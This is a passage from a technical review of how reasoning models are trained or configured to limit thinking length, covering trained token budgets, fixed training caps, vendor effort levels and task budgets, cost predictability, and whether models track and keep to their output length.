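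Wen and colleagues first trained the model on about 41,000 worked solutions. They set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, so a solution of 1,234 tokens would get a budget of 1,250. They wrote the budget into the prompt and placed the special tokens at the right points in the solution. Because of the rounding, solutions almost always ended slightly before the budget ran out, which taught the model to stop when it was done rather than use up the rest of the budget.

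Tagging is cheap, because any existing solution can serve as an example of keeping to some budget. It doesn't show the model how to solve the same problem in half the space, however. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning for that, with a reward made up of 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part is 0.15 multiplied by

max(1 − γ × ((budget − tokens used) / budget)², 0)

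where γ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for responses over it. With a budget of 2,000, a response of 1,800 tokens gets 99% of the length reward and one of 2,200 gets 84%. At 2,500 tokens the length reward reaches zero and stays there, so the formula treats a response of 2,600 tokens no differently from one of 8,000. L1-Exact's reward, by contrast, keeps falling with every extra token.

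Training started with a budget of 6,000 tokens and moved down in stages to 2,000, then finished with a random mixture of the four budgets. Wen and colleagues measured how often the 1.5-billion-parameter version finished by itself within various budgets on MATH-500:

| Training so far | Within 2,000 | Within 4,000 | Within 6,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
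| Then 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Then 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Then 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Then all four mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

Training on small budgets also improved adherence to large ones, which suggests that the model became briefer in general, not just better at adjusting to the stated budget. Even after all the training stages, it used more than 2,000 tokens on one in five problems.

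When a model overran its budget in the accuracy tests, software cut the reasoning at the limit, inserted a heading for the final answer and allowed 50 more tokens. The scores therefore reflect the combined effect of the training and the forced stop. On MATH-500 and a set of easier competition problems, the trained models scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals. On AIME 2024, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 16.3% at 2,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for the original. At 10,000 tokens, both scored 28.9%. Wen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems need long reasoning, and that the model lacks the skill to solve them both correctly and concisely.

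A version trained without the special tokens did worse than the version with eight. Reminders every 50 tokens worked less well than reminders every 250, so frequent interruptions themselves seem to hurt performance.

### Training only the stop

Most of these methods alter how the model reasons as well as when it stops. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, tried to change only when it stops. Their 14-billion-parameter model had learned from reasoning of at most 16,000 tokens, but 60% of the time on LiveCodeBench it filled its 40,960-token context before it finished reasoning.

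Teknium and colleagues had the model generate long reasoning on difficult science and programming questions. They kept the responses that hadn't finished by 30,000 tokens and inserted the marker that ends reasoning at that point. They then trained the model to predict only this marker and the token that closes the response, using the thousands of reasoning tokens before the marker as context. This avoids a known danger of training a model on its own output, which can make its text narrower and worse over time. The researchers describe the result as a counting behavior, in which the model stops after a certain number of tokens.

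| Question set | Score before | Score after | Unfinished before | Unfinished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0% | 0.1% |

Hermes 4's result is the most successful of the group at making a model stop. The model in the s1 experiments couldn't count tokens reliably, but it had a harder task, since it had to obey any number in the prompt, while Hermes 4 had to learn only one fixed number.

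The score on LiveCodeBench rose by 13.9 points while the share of unfinished responses fell by 59.9 points. If nothing else changed, about a quarter of the newly finished responses were correct. Forcing an end-of-thinking marker might have finished some of them without training, because Teknium and colleagues noticed that the original model still gave an answer when they closed its unfinished reasoning for it. The trained model stops by itself on any serving software, including software with no budget control. But it can't adapt to a different budget, so a stop learned at 30,000 tokens doesn't help an operator who wants 5,000.

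### The price of one fixed budget

Developers often limit response length during reinforcement learning to save money. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to keep to this limit out of habit. They trained three small open models, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on mathematics problems and cut off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens, which the prompt didn't mention. Attempts that were cut off before giving an answer earned no reward.

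They tested each trained model on 60 AIME problems, both at the training cap and with far more room. The differences from the original model, in percentage points, are averages over three training runs:

| Model | Training cap | Difference at the cap | Difference at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 (at 64,000) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 (at 64,000) |
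| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 (at 16,000) |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 (at 16,000) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 (at 16,000) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 (at 16,000) |

In all 18 runs, the trained model did better than the original at the training cap but worse when more tokens were available. With 64,000 tokens available, the original Qwen model used about 27,000 on average, while the version trained with a 4,000-token cap used about 5,000. A developer who tested only at the training cap would see a large improvement and miss the loss at larger budgets.

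The gains from training look bigger than they are at the cap, because the original models rarely finish within it. At 4,000 tokens, the original Qwen model reached the limit on every AIME problem. When Zavidnyi and colleagues closed its thinking there and asked for an answer, its score rose by 8.9 points with no training. That leaves roughly 26 of the 34.8 points attributable to training. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the same intervention added 56.2 points, so a forced stop achieves much of the gain that might otherwise be credited to training.

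An operator can't recover the loss by prolonging the reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the trained Qwen model's end marker and answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its AIME score didn't change. They take this as a sign that training had compressed the reasoning itself. However, continuation cues are an imperfect test because they often fail on models without this training too.

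To find the cause, they varied the training of the Qwen model one element at a time. Standard training here caps each attempt at 8,000 tokens and gives no reward to an attempt that hits the cap. In the last two rows, the model was trained to imitate its own correct solutions of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME score at 8,000 tokens | AIME score at 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2 | 78.8 |
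| Standard | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Extra penalty for length near the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Attempts that hit the cap ignored | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the original model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Easier problems, which rarely hit the cap | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| An answer forced from attempts that hit the cap | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Imitation of solutions that ended naturally | 7.8 | 83.0 |
| Imitation of solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5 | 40.4 |

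Most of these scores have margins of error of around 10 points, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is clear enough. Changes that raised the score at 8,000 tokens generally lowered it at 64,000, and no variant both kept the gain at 8,000 and matched the original model at 64,000.

The two imitation experiments are the most informative because both used short, correct solutions and differed only in how the reasoning ended. Training on reasoning that the model had finished by itself did no harm, whereas training on reasoning that the researchers had cut short produced the largest loss in the table. NVIDIA also trains on truncated reasoning, but only 3% of Nemotron 3 Nano's traces were truncated. Hermes 4's training cut the reasoning late and kept the reasoning tokens from affecting the weights. These differences would plausibly reduce the harm.

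Zavidnyi and colleagues' results from forcing an answer during training seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who did much the same and got better results under tight budgets. The difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Xu and colleagues forced the end marker in testing as well as in training. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped generation at 8,000 tokens in testing, and a model whose reasoning had always been closed for it in training would not have learned to finish in time. If that is right, an operator who trains a model under forced stops has to keep using them after training.

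The finding is a warning about a single, unstated cap, and supporters of trained budgets can reply that they state the budget and vary it. Zavidnyi and colleagues themselves suggest both as possible remedies. BudgetThinker's results slightly support this reply. With 10,000 tokens, its accuracy was 85.2% after the training stage with a 2,000-token budget and 87.4% after the final mixture of budgets, a difference of 11 problems out of 500.

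L1's results are less encouraging. DeepScaleR scored 40.2% on AIME 2024 and 27.3% on AIME 2025. A version that Aggarwal and Welleck retrained with a 4,000-token limit, but no stated budgets, scored 32.1% and 25.4%. L1-Exact scored 24.8% and 22.5%, and L1-Max scored 27.3% and 21.5%. Each set has only 30 problems, so the order of the last three models is uncertain, but all of them scored below DeepScaleR on both sets. L1's targets also ended at 4,000 tokens, so these tests don't show whether asking for 20,000 would restore the lost accuracy.

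Losing the ability to use a large budget sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. On LiveCodeBench with 64,000 tokens available, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token budget scored 1.0 point below the original while using an average of about 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 2.2 points lower and used less than half as many tokens. The losses were concentrated on problems where the original model benefited from long reasoning.

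### When a penalty falls on the hard cases

The same concentration appears in a milder kind of training that penalizes length but doesn't cut reasoning off at the budget. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained models that choose among listed options, such as approving, denying or escalating a request under a written policy, and give a probability for each. The models reason only when their immediate answer is uncertain. The reward was how much the probabilities improved after reasoning, minus 0.0001 for each token beyond a soft budget. With a budget of 512 tokens, a trace of 1,512 tokens would lose 0.1.

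Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on DecisionPivot, a set of programmatically generated questions in pairs. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail that changes the right answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| Soft budget of 512 | 52.9% |
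| Soft budget of 2,048 | 59.2% |
| Soft budget of 3,072 | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 61.7% |

The 512-token budget roughly halved the reasoning from about 2,100 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Dropping the penalty gave the best accuracy, but about a third of the traces failed to end within the 4,096 tokens allowed, compared with about a tenth at the 3,072-token budget. Zhuang and colleagues chose the 3,072-token budget for the models they released, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the starting model's.

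On a more general set of 2,986 questions, accuracy varied by no more than 0.6 points across all of these settings. A developer who looked only at that set would have concluded that the 512-token budget had little effect on accuracy. The loss appears when the results are split by how many tokens the model previously used to reason about each question. With the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095.

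A penalty can also help when a model's main problem is failing to stop. Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model finished 45.9% of its traces on the general set. With a soft budget of 3,072 tokens, it finished 93.9%. Its average trace fell from 2,494 tokens to 868, and its score on DecisionPivot rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. The budget was set in training rather than in the prompt, so an operator can't raise it for a hard case.

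### Small models and mathematics

The most detailed evidence on stated budgets comes from small open models solving mathematics problems. L1 has 1.5 billion parameters, and BudgetThinker has versions with 1.5 and 7 billion. Mathematics suits this kind of training because software can check the answers and longer reasoning often helps. Many of the tasks operators pay for differ from mathematics in these respects.

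L1 kept to its targets much less closely outside mathematics. The average error was about 21% on science and law-school admission questions and 41% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. With the 500 extra training steps, these errors fell to 11% and 24%. MMLU errors were largest at the longer targets, where Aggarwal and Welleck think there was little left to reason about. These tests are all multiple-choice, so they don't show whether L1 could budget for an essay or a long report.

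The largest model in the work on programming has 14 billion parameters, and Zhuang and colleagues trained one with 27 billion. Their model already finished 97.2% of its traces in about 300 tokens before reinforcement learning, and the length penalty made no clear difference. Teknium and colleagues also saw no need to train their 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions to stop reasoning. Larger models may be less prone to endless reasoning, but these cases don't show whether they would follow a stated budget more closely or lose as much from training under a fixed cap. Zavidnyi and colleagues list larger models and other reasoning tasks among the things still to test.

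Training a model to keep to a budget is harder when tasks involve tools. Xu and colleagues assume that a response divides into one stretch of thinking and one answer, and they acknowledge that some tasks mix the two. A model that searches, reads the results and thinks again can't predict at the start how much thinking the task will need, so even if it has been trained well to plan for 4,000 tokens, its plan could be out of date after the first search.

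## The case for effort levels and the model's own judgement

An operator can choose only a general effort level, let the model decide how long to think, and set a high cap on total output in case a response gets far too long. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer this for their current models. Supporters argue that the model is a better judge of how much thinking a request needs than an operator who picks one number for every request.

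The developers' guides mostly explain how to use the settings, so the argument for them is often implicit. The plainest statement of it is in *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. As of 4 November 2026, AWS claims there that letting Claude decide how much to think "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but gives no figures to support this.

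### Why one number suits few requests

An operator has to choose a thinking budget before the model starts reasoning, whereas the model's score for the end marker depends on the question and all the reasoning so far. If training has gone well, the marker becomes likely once the model has solved an easy problem and stays unlikely while the model is partway through a hard one.

Suppose an assistant receives ten requests. Eight have a natural length of 300 thinking tokens, one of 3,000 and one of 12,000. A forced stop at 2,000 tokens, which is above the average of 1,740, would cut off the two hardest requests and save no tokens on the other eight. Raising the limit to 12,000 would let every request finish but wouldn't save any tokens.

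An effort level that halved the thinking on every request would use 8,700 tokens instead of 17,400, including 6,000 on the hardest request. That might still be too few, but the model would have started with an instruction in the prompt to be brief.

Zhuang and colleagues' results with a soft budget are consistent with this, since the budget helped on questions that had needed little reasoning and hurt on those that had needed a lot.

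The argument holds only if a model thinks for a long time because the problem is hard. Twist and colleagues' looping models are a counterexample, since they used up their whole allowance on repetition. The operator's judgement is also still needed. Anthropic's *Effort*, as it stood on 23 November 2026, recommends low effort for simple queries and high effort for complex reasoning, so someone still has to sort the requests, if only roughly.

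### Anthropic's move away from token budgets

Anthropic used to let operators set a thinking budget with a parameter called budget_tokens. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, as it stood on 14 November 2026, the budget had to be at least 1,024 tokens and normally lower than max_tokens, the limit on total output. It was "a target rather than a strict cap". Claude could stop well before reaching it, and the number of tokens used varied with the task.

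Anthropic's system wrote the budget into the prompt, which made it awkward to adjust. Servers can save money in long conversations by storing the processed form of earlier text and reusing it, but only if the text hasn't changed. In Anthropic's demonstration, raising the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the third request of a conversation made the server process 1,370 stored tokens again.

Anthropic therefore advises operators to keep one budget throughout a stored conversation, even though its questions may differ in difficulty. Changing the effort level for a whole request can cause the same problem, but several newer models accept a new level partway through a conversation without losing the stored text.

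Adaptive thinking has replaced the token budget in newer Claude models. With a fixed budget, Claude thinks on every request. In adaptive mode, it decides whether to think and for how long, and the operator influences that decision through the effort level. Anthropic has deprecated the budget_tokens parameter on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it still works but is no longer recommended. Models numbered 4.7 and later reject any request that includes it. Some older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, accept only the token budget.

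AWS's performance claim compares these two modes, but they differ in more than how the length of thinking is set. Adaptive thinking also lets Claude think between tool calls, for instance after reading a search result, which the older mode doesn't allow on Claude Opus 4.6. An improvement on tasks with tools might therefore come from the timing of the thinking, and comparing the two modes wouldn't show how much the model's choice of length contributed.

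### What an effort level changes

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about a sufficiently difficult problem, but less than it would about the same problem at a higher level. Most of the current models have five levels:

| Level | Thinking, according to AWS | Typical use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| low | Minimal, skipped for simple tasks | Simple tasks that need speed and low cost |
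| medium | Moderate, may be skipped for very simple queries | Tasks that balance speed, cost and performance |
| high | Always, and deep on complex tasks | Complex reasoning and difficult programming |
| xhigh | Always, with extended depth | Programming and other tool-based tasks of over 30 minutes |
| max | Always, with no constraint on depth | The deepest reasoning and most thorough analysis |

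"Always" is too strong. AWS writes elsewhere on the page that Claude "will almost always think" at the high level, and Anthropic notes that Claude can skip thinking at any level when a request only passes on a tool's result.

Effort also applies to the text of the answer and to tool calls, even with thinking switched off, so lowering it can save tokens that a thinking budget can't affect. At lower levels, Anthropic expects Claude to combine several operations into one tool call, make fewer calls overall and start work without explaining its plan. At higher levels, Claude may describe its plan first and summarize its changes in detail afterwards.

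Some of those savings come from doing less of the task. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early when it is working from a long set of instructions. An operator who tracked only thinking tokens would miss this.

The effort level's effect on the answer varies by model. Anthropic says effort affects every token in the response, but that it barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies and doesn't reliably shorten those of Claude Opus 5. For both models, the company recommends asking for a shorter answer in the prompt.

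The amount of thinking a model does at a given effort level varies between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount at each level than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Claude Sonnet 5 at medium is comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high, and Claude Opus 4.7 keeps to its levels more strictly than Claude Opus 4.6. Defaults change too. A program that doesn't specify a level runs at high on Claude Opus 5 but at medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so upgrading the model lowers the effort.

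Anthropic recommends that operators test each new model at several effort levels on their own tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain at high effort, and max often adds only a little over xhigh at greater cost. Claude Opus 4.7 can overthink at max on some tasks that require output in a fixed structure.

### How a model learns its levels

Developers have published little about how they train effort levels. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, briefly describes training them to support low, medium and high reasoning. The operator selects a level by putting a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Higher levels produce longer reasoning on average.

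This is a trained response to words in the prompt, much like L1's response to a stated number of tokens. Anyone can check L1's output against that number, but "low" doesn't specify a length to check against. The card's claim is also about averages, so individual responses at low effort could still be very long.

### Budgets for a whole task

Anthropic still lets operators state a token budget for a whole task. As of 19 June 2026, these task budgets were a trial feature on four models, with a minimum of 20,000 tokens. Effort controls how deeply Claude reasons at each step, while the task budget is meant to guide how much work it does in total.

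Only the model receives the countdown of remaining tokens. The countdown covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and the answer, but not earlier parts of the conversation that the operator's program resends with each request.

Anthropic illustrates the count with a security check of some software. The budget is 100,000 tokens and the task takes three turns:

| Turn | New tokens counted | Total for the turn | Tokens left |
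|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of thinking and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results, 4,000 of thinking and a second tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results, 6,000 for the final report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The task uses 19,000 tokens of its budget. Claude wrote 15,000, and the other 4,000 came from tools. Over the three requests, the program also sent about 20,800 tokens of input, much of it repeated, so an operator can't calculate the bill from the countdown.

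Keeping an accurate count can be difficult. Some programs replace early conversation history with a summary, which leaves the server with no record of how much of the budget the task has already used. The operator then has to supply the remaining budget, or the countdown restarts from the full amount. If the operator supplies a reduced budget but also sends the full history, the countdown falls too quickly and Claude finishes early.

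Task budgets don't enforce a limit, although Anthropic lists a "predictable per-task cost or latency ceiling to enforce" among the reasons to use them. Claude may go over the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The enforced limit is max_tokens, which applies to each request separately. If a task takes ten requests and each is capped at 128,000 tokens, the enforced maximum is 1.28 million output tokens, whatever the task budget.

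Anthropic's advice on choosing a budget also suggests that the budget is meant to guide pacing. It recommends measuring how many tokens tasks use without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. Most tasks would finish well within that budget. Claude may cut a task down or decline it if the budget is clearly too small.

### OpenAI and Google

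As of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's guide lists seven possible effort values: "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". Each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, doesn't accept "none". The value guides how much the model thinks, but at any value the model uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks. By design, then, two requests at "medium" can use very different numbers of tokens.

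Some of OpenAI's models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each answer, and OpenAI charges for all of that work. The operator sets the mode and the effort level separately, so a low-effort request in pro mode isn't necessarily cheap.

Google has made a change similar to Anthropic's. It introduced a thinkingBudget parameter with its Gemini 2.5 models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the budget could be set from 128 to 32,768 tokens. A value of −1 let the model decide, and on some models 0 turned thinking off. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, as it stood on 24 September 2026, operators instead choose from up to four thinking levels: minimal, low, medium and high.

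The budget was never strict. Google warns in a separate guide (as of 6 September 2026) that the model "might overflow or underflow the token budget". Google Cloud's *Thinking* (as of 22 August 2026) first describes the budget as an upper limit on thinking tokens and, a paragraph later, as a soft limit under which totals can vary.

Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025), in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, introduced Google's new levels as relative guidelines rather than "strict token guarantees". Even at the lowest level, minimal, the model may still reason briefly about complex tasks.

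Google has been less strict than Anthropic about dropping the token budget. Gemini 3 models still accept it so that older programs keep working, though Google warns that using it with Gemini 3 Pro may result in unexpected performance. A request that sets both a budget and a level returns an error.

### The cap as a backstop

The guarantees that come with these settings differ sharply:

| Developer | Setting | What the operator sets | Documented guarantee |
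|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | budget_tokens | Thinking tokens | None, a target |
| Anthropic | effort | A level | None, a behavioral signal |
| Anthropic | task_budget | Tokens for a whole task | None, advisory |
| Anthropic | max_tokens | Total output tokens per request | Enforced |
| OpenAI | reasoning.effort | A level | None, guides the model |
| OpenAI | max_output_tokens | Total output tokens per request | Enforced |
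| Google | thinkingBudget | Thinking tokens | None, may run over or under |
| Google | thinking_level | A level | None, a relative guideline |
| Google | max_output_tokens | Total output tokens per request | Enforced |

Only the settings that cap total output are enforced. None of the nine enforces a limit on the thinking alone, as a forced end marker does.

The caps are a poor way to shorten thinking. Google explains that its cap is a hard cutoff enforced by the infrastructure, and that the model doesn't adjust its thinking to fit. With a high thinking level and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the model would reason as it would without a cap until the software stopped it, possibly before any answer. Google advises lowering the thinking level to save time or money, and avoiding small caps.

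OpenAI shows developers how to prepare for such a failure. In its example, a program requests a short script at medium effort with a cap of 300 tokens. If the response is marked incomplete, the program checks whether there is any partial output to show or the tokens ran out during reasoning.

Anthropic recommends caps far above what most requests use. It suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for several models at the two highest effort levels. For programming work with tools on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it suggests 128,000, the most the model allows. A cap that high can end a loop, but it doesn't affect the length of an ordinary response.

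### The objection about cost

Critics object that effort levels make costs hard to predict. Anthropic partly concedes this, since it still describes the older token budgets as useful for "predictable latency or precise control over thinking costs". Customers can't get that control on Anthropic's newer models, which don't accept token budgets.

One reply is that customers have lost less than it seems, because token budgets at Anthropic and Google were only ever targets and didn't guarantee a maximum cost either. Still, a target of 10,000 tokens gave operators a number to plan with and check usage against afterwards, which an effort level like "medium" doesn't.

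The developers also point to the total output cap, which does set a maximum for each request. The cap is less useful the further it is above normal use. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million output tokens, a typical 2,000-token response would cost 4 cents, while a 64,000-token cap would allow a response to cost $1.28, or 32 times as much. That gives the operator some protection against disaster but little help with a monthly budget.

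The guides rely on measurement for the monthly total. All three developers report how many thinking tokens each response used, so an operator can run a sample of real requests at each level and calculate an average. This works well if most requests use similar amounts, but less well if a few long responses account for most of the total. In the invented set of ten requests, the hardest one uses 69% of the thinking tokens, so a second like it would raise the total by 69%. In the forum post *thinkingLevel*, one developer complained that 10% of calls at Google's low level accounted for 90% of thinking costs.

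Measurements also go out of date, because a new model may use a different number of tokens at the same effort level. A company would have to repeat its tests each time it changed models. Supporters of effort levels can fairly answer that a fixed number of tokens needs retesting too, since a new model may give better or worse answers within the same 2,000 tokens. With an effort level, though, the cost may change as well as the quality.

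The developers also have a commercial interest in this dispute, because they charge for thinking tokens. Even so, Anthropic encourages customers to use low and medium effort wherever tests show that quality holds up, and OpenAI advises using xhigh only when tests show a clear benefit.

An operator could have both kinds of control if developers combined an effort level with a forced end marker. The model would normally decide when to stop thinking, and the software would step in only at a high limit, with tokens reserved for an answer. Operators who run open-weight models can already do this with serving software such as vLLM. The settings in the table let customers of the three large developers cap the whole response, but not the thinking separately.

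## Do models keep to the budgets they are told?

Trained budgets and effort levels both depend on the model following an instruction about length. If ordinary reasoning models already did this well, operators would rarely need software to cut the thinking off. Most measurements suggest that these models respond only weakly to a stated budget. Some tests also set the budget well above the model's natural length, so a model can stay within it without shortening its reasoning.

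### A test of budgets in the prompt

Verma tested Qwen3-8B and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The prompt asked the model to keep its thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and no software enforced the number. The results cover five random seeds:

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B, average tokens used | Qwen3-8B, adherence error | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B, average tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B, adherence error | Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy |
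|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0% | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0% | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3% | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over a budget of 256 tokens on 82.5% of the problems and a budget of 1,024 tokens on 15.7%. When the budget is a maximum, only these overruns count as failures, because a model that finishes early has kept to the budget.

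Verma concludes that each model tends toward a length that depends on the problem. A model that always used about 600 tokens would make similar errors, overshooting a budget of 256 and undershooting one of 1,024. But the stated budget seems to have worked as a weak hint, since raising it fourfold increased Qwen3-8B's thinking by 70% and the larger model's by 42%.

Verma attributes the small differences in accuracy to variation between seeds and suggests that the models were already thinking as much as these problems required. The results don't show that 256 tokens would have been enough, because neither model kept to 256 on average. GSM8K is also easy for both models, so there were few wrong answers that a larger budget could help correct. In code generation, where natural lengths are much greater, Twist and colleagues also found that models didn't reliably keep to a token budget stated in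 the prompt.

### Budgets sent as a setting

Operators of commercial models often send the budget as a separate setting. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, studied whether longer thinking reduces cognitive biases in business decisions, and recorded how many thinking tokens each call used. The calls went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. These are the average thinking tokens at each ceiling:

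| Model | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its ceiling, even though Anthropic describes the budget as only a target. But it never came close to the two larger ceilings, so only the calls at 1,024 tokens are much evidence of whether it would stop at its ceiling.

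GPT-5.1 did almost the same amount of thinking at all three ceilings. According to OpenRouter's documentation, the service converts the ceiling into an effort level for OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling on 79% of calls and Qwen3 on 52%. OpenRouter's documentation doesn't explain how providers of open-weight models handle the budget, so the models may never have received it. The result is a reason for operators to be cautious about sending budgets through an intermediary, but it is weak evidence that the models disregarded an instruction.

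*TimeStampEval* (2025) reports a similar plateau in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. Setting a large budget in a case like this doesn't use extra tokens, but the test doesn't show what the model would do with a budget of 300.

One user had the opposite problem with Gemini 3 Pro, for which Google advises against token budgets. In the forum post *Vertex ai Gemini API thinking token exceeds the thinking budget limit*, the user complained that neither a budget nor a thinking level kept the model below 2,000 to 3,000 thinking tokens when it read text from images. The user didn't give the values of either setting, so the adherence error can't be calculated.

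Training can make models keep much closer to a stated budget. L1, a small model trained to do this, had an average error of about 3% on mathematics. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) cites both L1 and the Elastic Reasoning models of Xu and colleagues as evidence that models can match a given budget. Only L1 supports that claim directly, because Xu and colleagues never told their models the budget and used software to end the thinking. A model without training like L1's might miss its budget because it doesn't know how much it has written, or because it can't shorten its reasoning on request.

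### Whether a model knows how much it has written

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries with targets of 100 to 400 tokens. They then showed each summary to the model that had written it and asked the model to estimate the length. The estimates were further off for longer summaries. Of the two Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length better also kept closer to its targets.

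Llama-3.1-8B estimated length much better in words than in tokens, and it also followed word limits more closely than token limits. Tokens are an unusual unit for a model because its training text rarely mentions token counts.

Xiao and colleagues then added an external counter. At the end of a sentence, their software paused the model and inserted the number of tokens used so far. On summaries of government reports, it had these effects:

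| Model | Average error, no counter | Average error, counter | Within 10 tokens, no counter | Within 10 tokens, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 tokens | 61 tokens | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 tokens | 23 tokens | 15% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 tokens | 34 tokens | 6% | 41% |

The counter helped two of the models a lot, so losing count probably caused much of their error. With the counter, the smallest model hit the target more often, but its misses were larger. Adding a worked example to the prompt cut its average error to 26 tokens. On general questions, the models sometimes gave worse answers in order to reach the target length. A summary is easier to fit to a length than a proof, because the writer can leave out a detail and still finish.

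Larger models have similar trouble. *TASE* (2025) found that most models became much less accurate at counting tokens and writing to an exact length as the length grew from a few tokens to a moderate number. OpenAI's o3 was a clear exception. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether newer models could estimate how much text was already in their context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate, and GPT-5.4 came closest of the three models tested. A model that underestimates its use will tend to overrun a budget. Inserting a token count improved the estimates, and a recent count helped more than an older one. These results support designs such as Anthropic's countdown and the reminder tokens in BudgetThinker.

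A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, may also contain information about response length that can't be obtained by asking the model. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in several open models by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how many tokens remained in the response.

On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, guessing the median number of remaining tokens gave an average error of 70 tokens. Predicting the total length from the hidden state at the end of the question, then counting down by one at each token, reduced the error to 44. Making a new prediction from the hidden state at every token reduced it to 37. The hidden state therefore contains a rough forecast of the length before the model writes anything, and that forecast often changes as the model writes. Some of the forecast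 reflects the kind of question, since predicting from the prompt's wording and length achieved about half of the improvement at the start.

The forecast of remaining length also rose when Qwen3-4B changed course with the word "Wait". Across 55 uses, it rose by an average of 73 tokens in one step, while at comparable points without "Wait" it fell by about one. Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may be reacting to the word itself, not to a plan to do more work. They also lengthened Llama's responses by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states and shortened them by subtracting it, so the direction has some influence on length.

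The responses were mostly a few hundred tokens long, and Merzouk and colleagues excluded those that never ended, so the results may not apply to a model that thinks for 20,000 tokens. The probe also predicts how long the response will be if the model carries on as it is. To keep to a budget, the model would have to compare that prediction with the number in the prompt and change its approach when the two differ. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't reward it for doing this.

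### Whether instructions carry over to the reasoning

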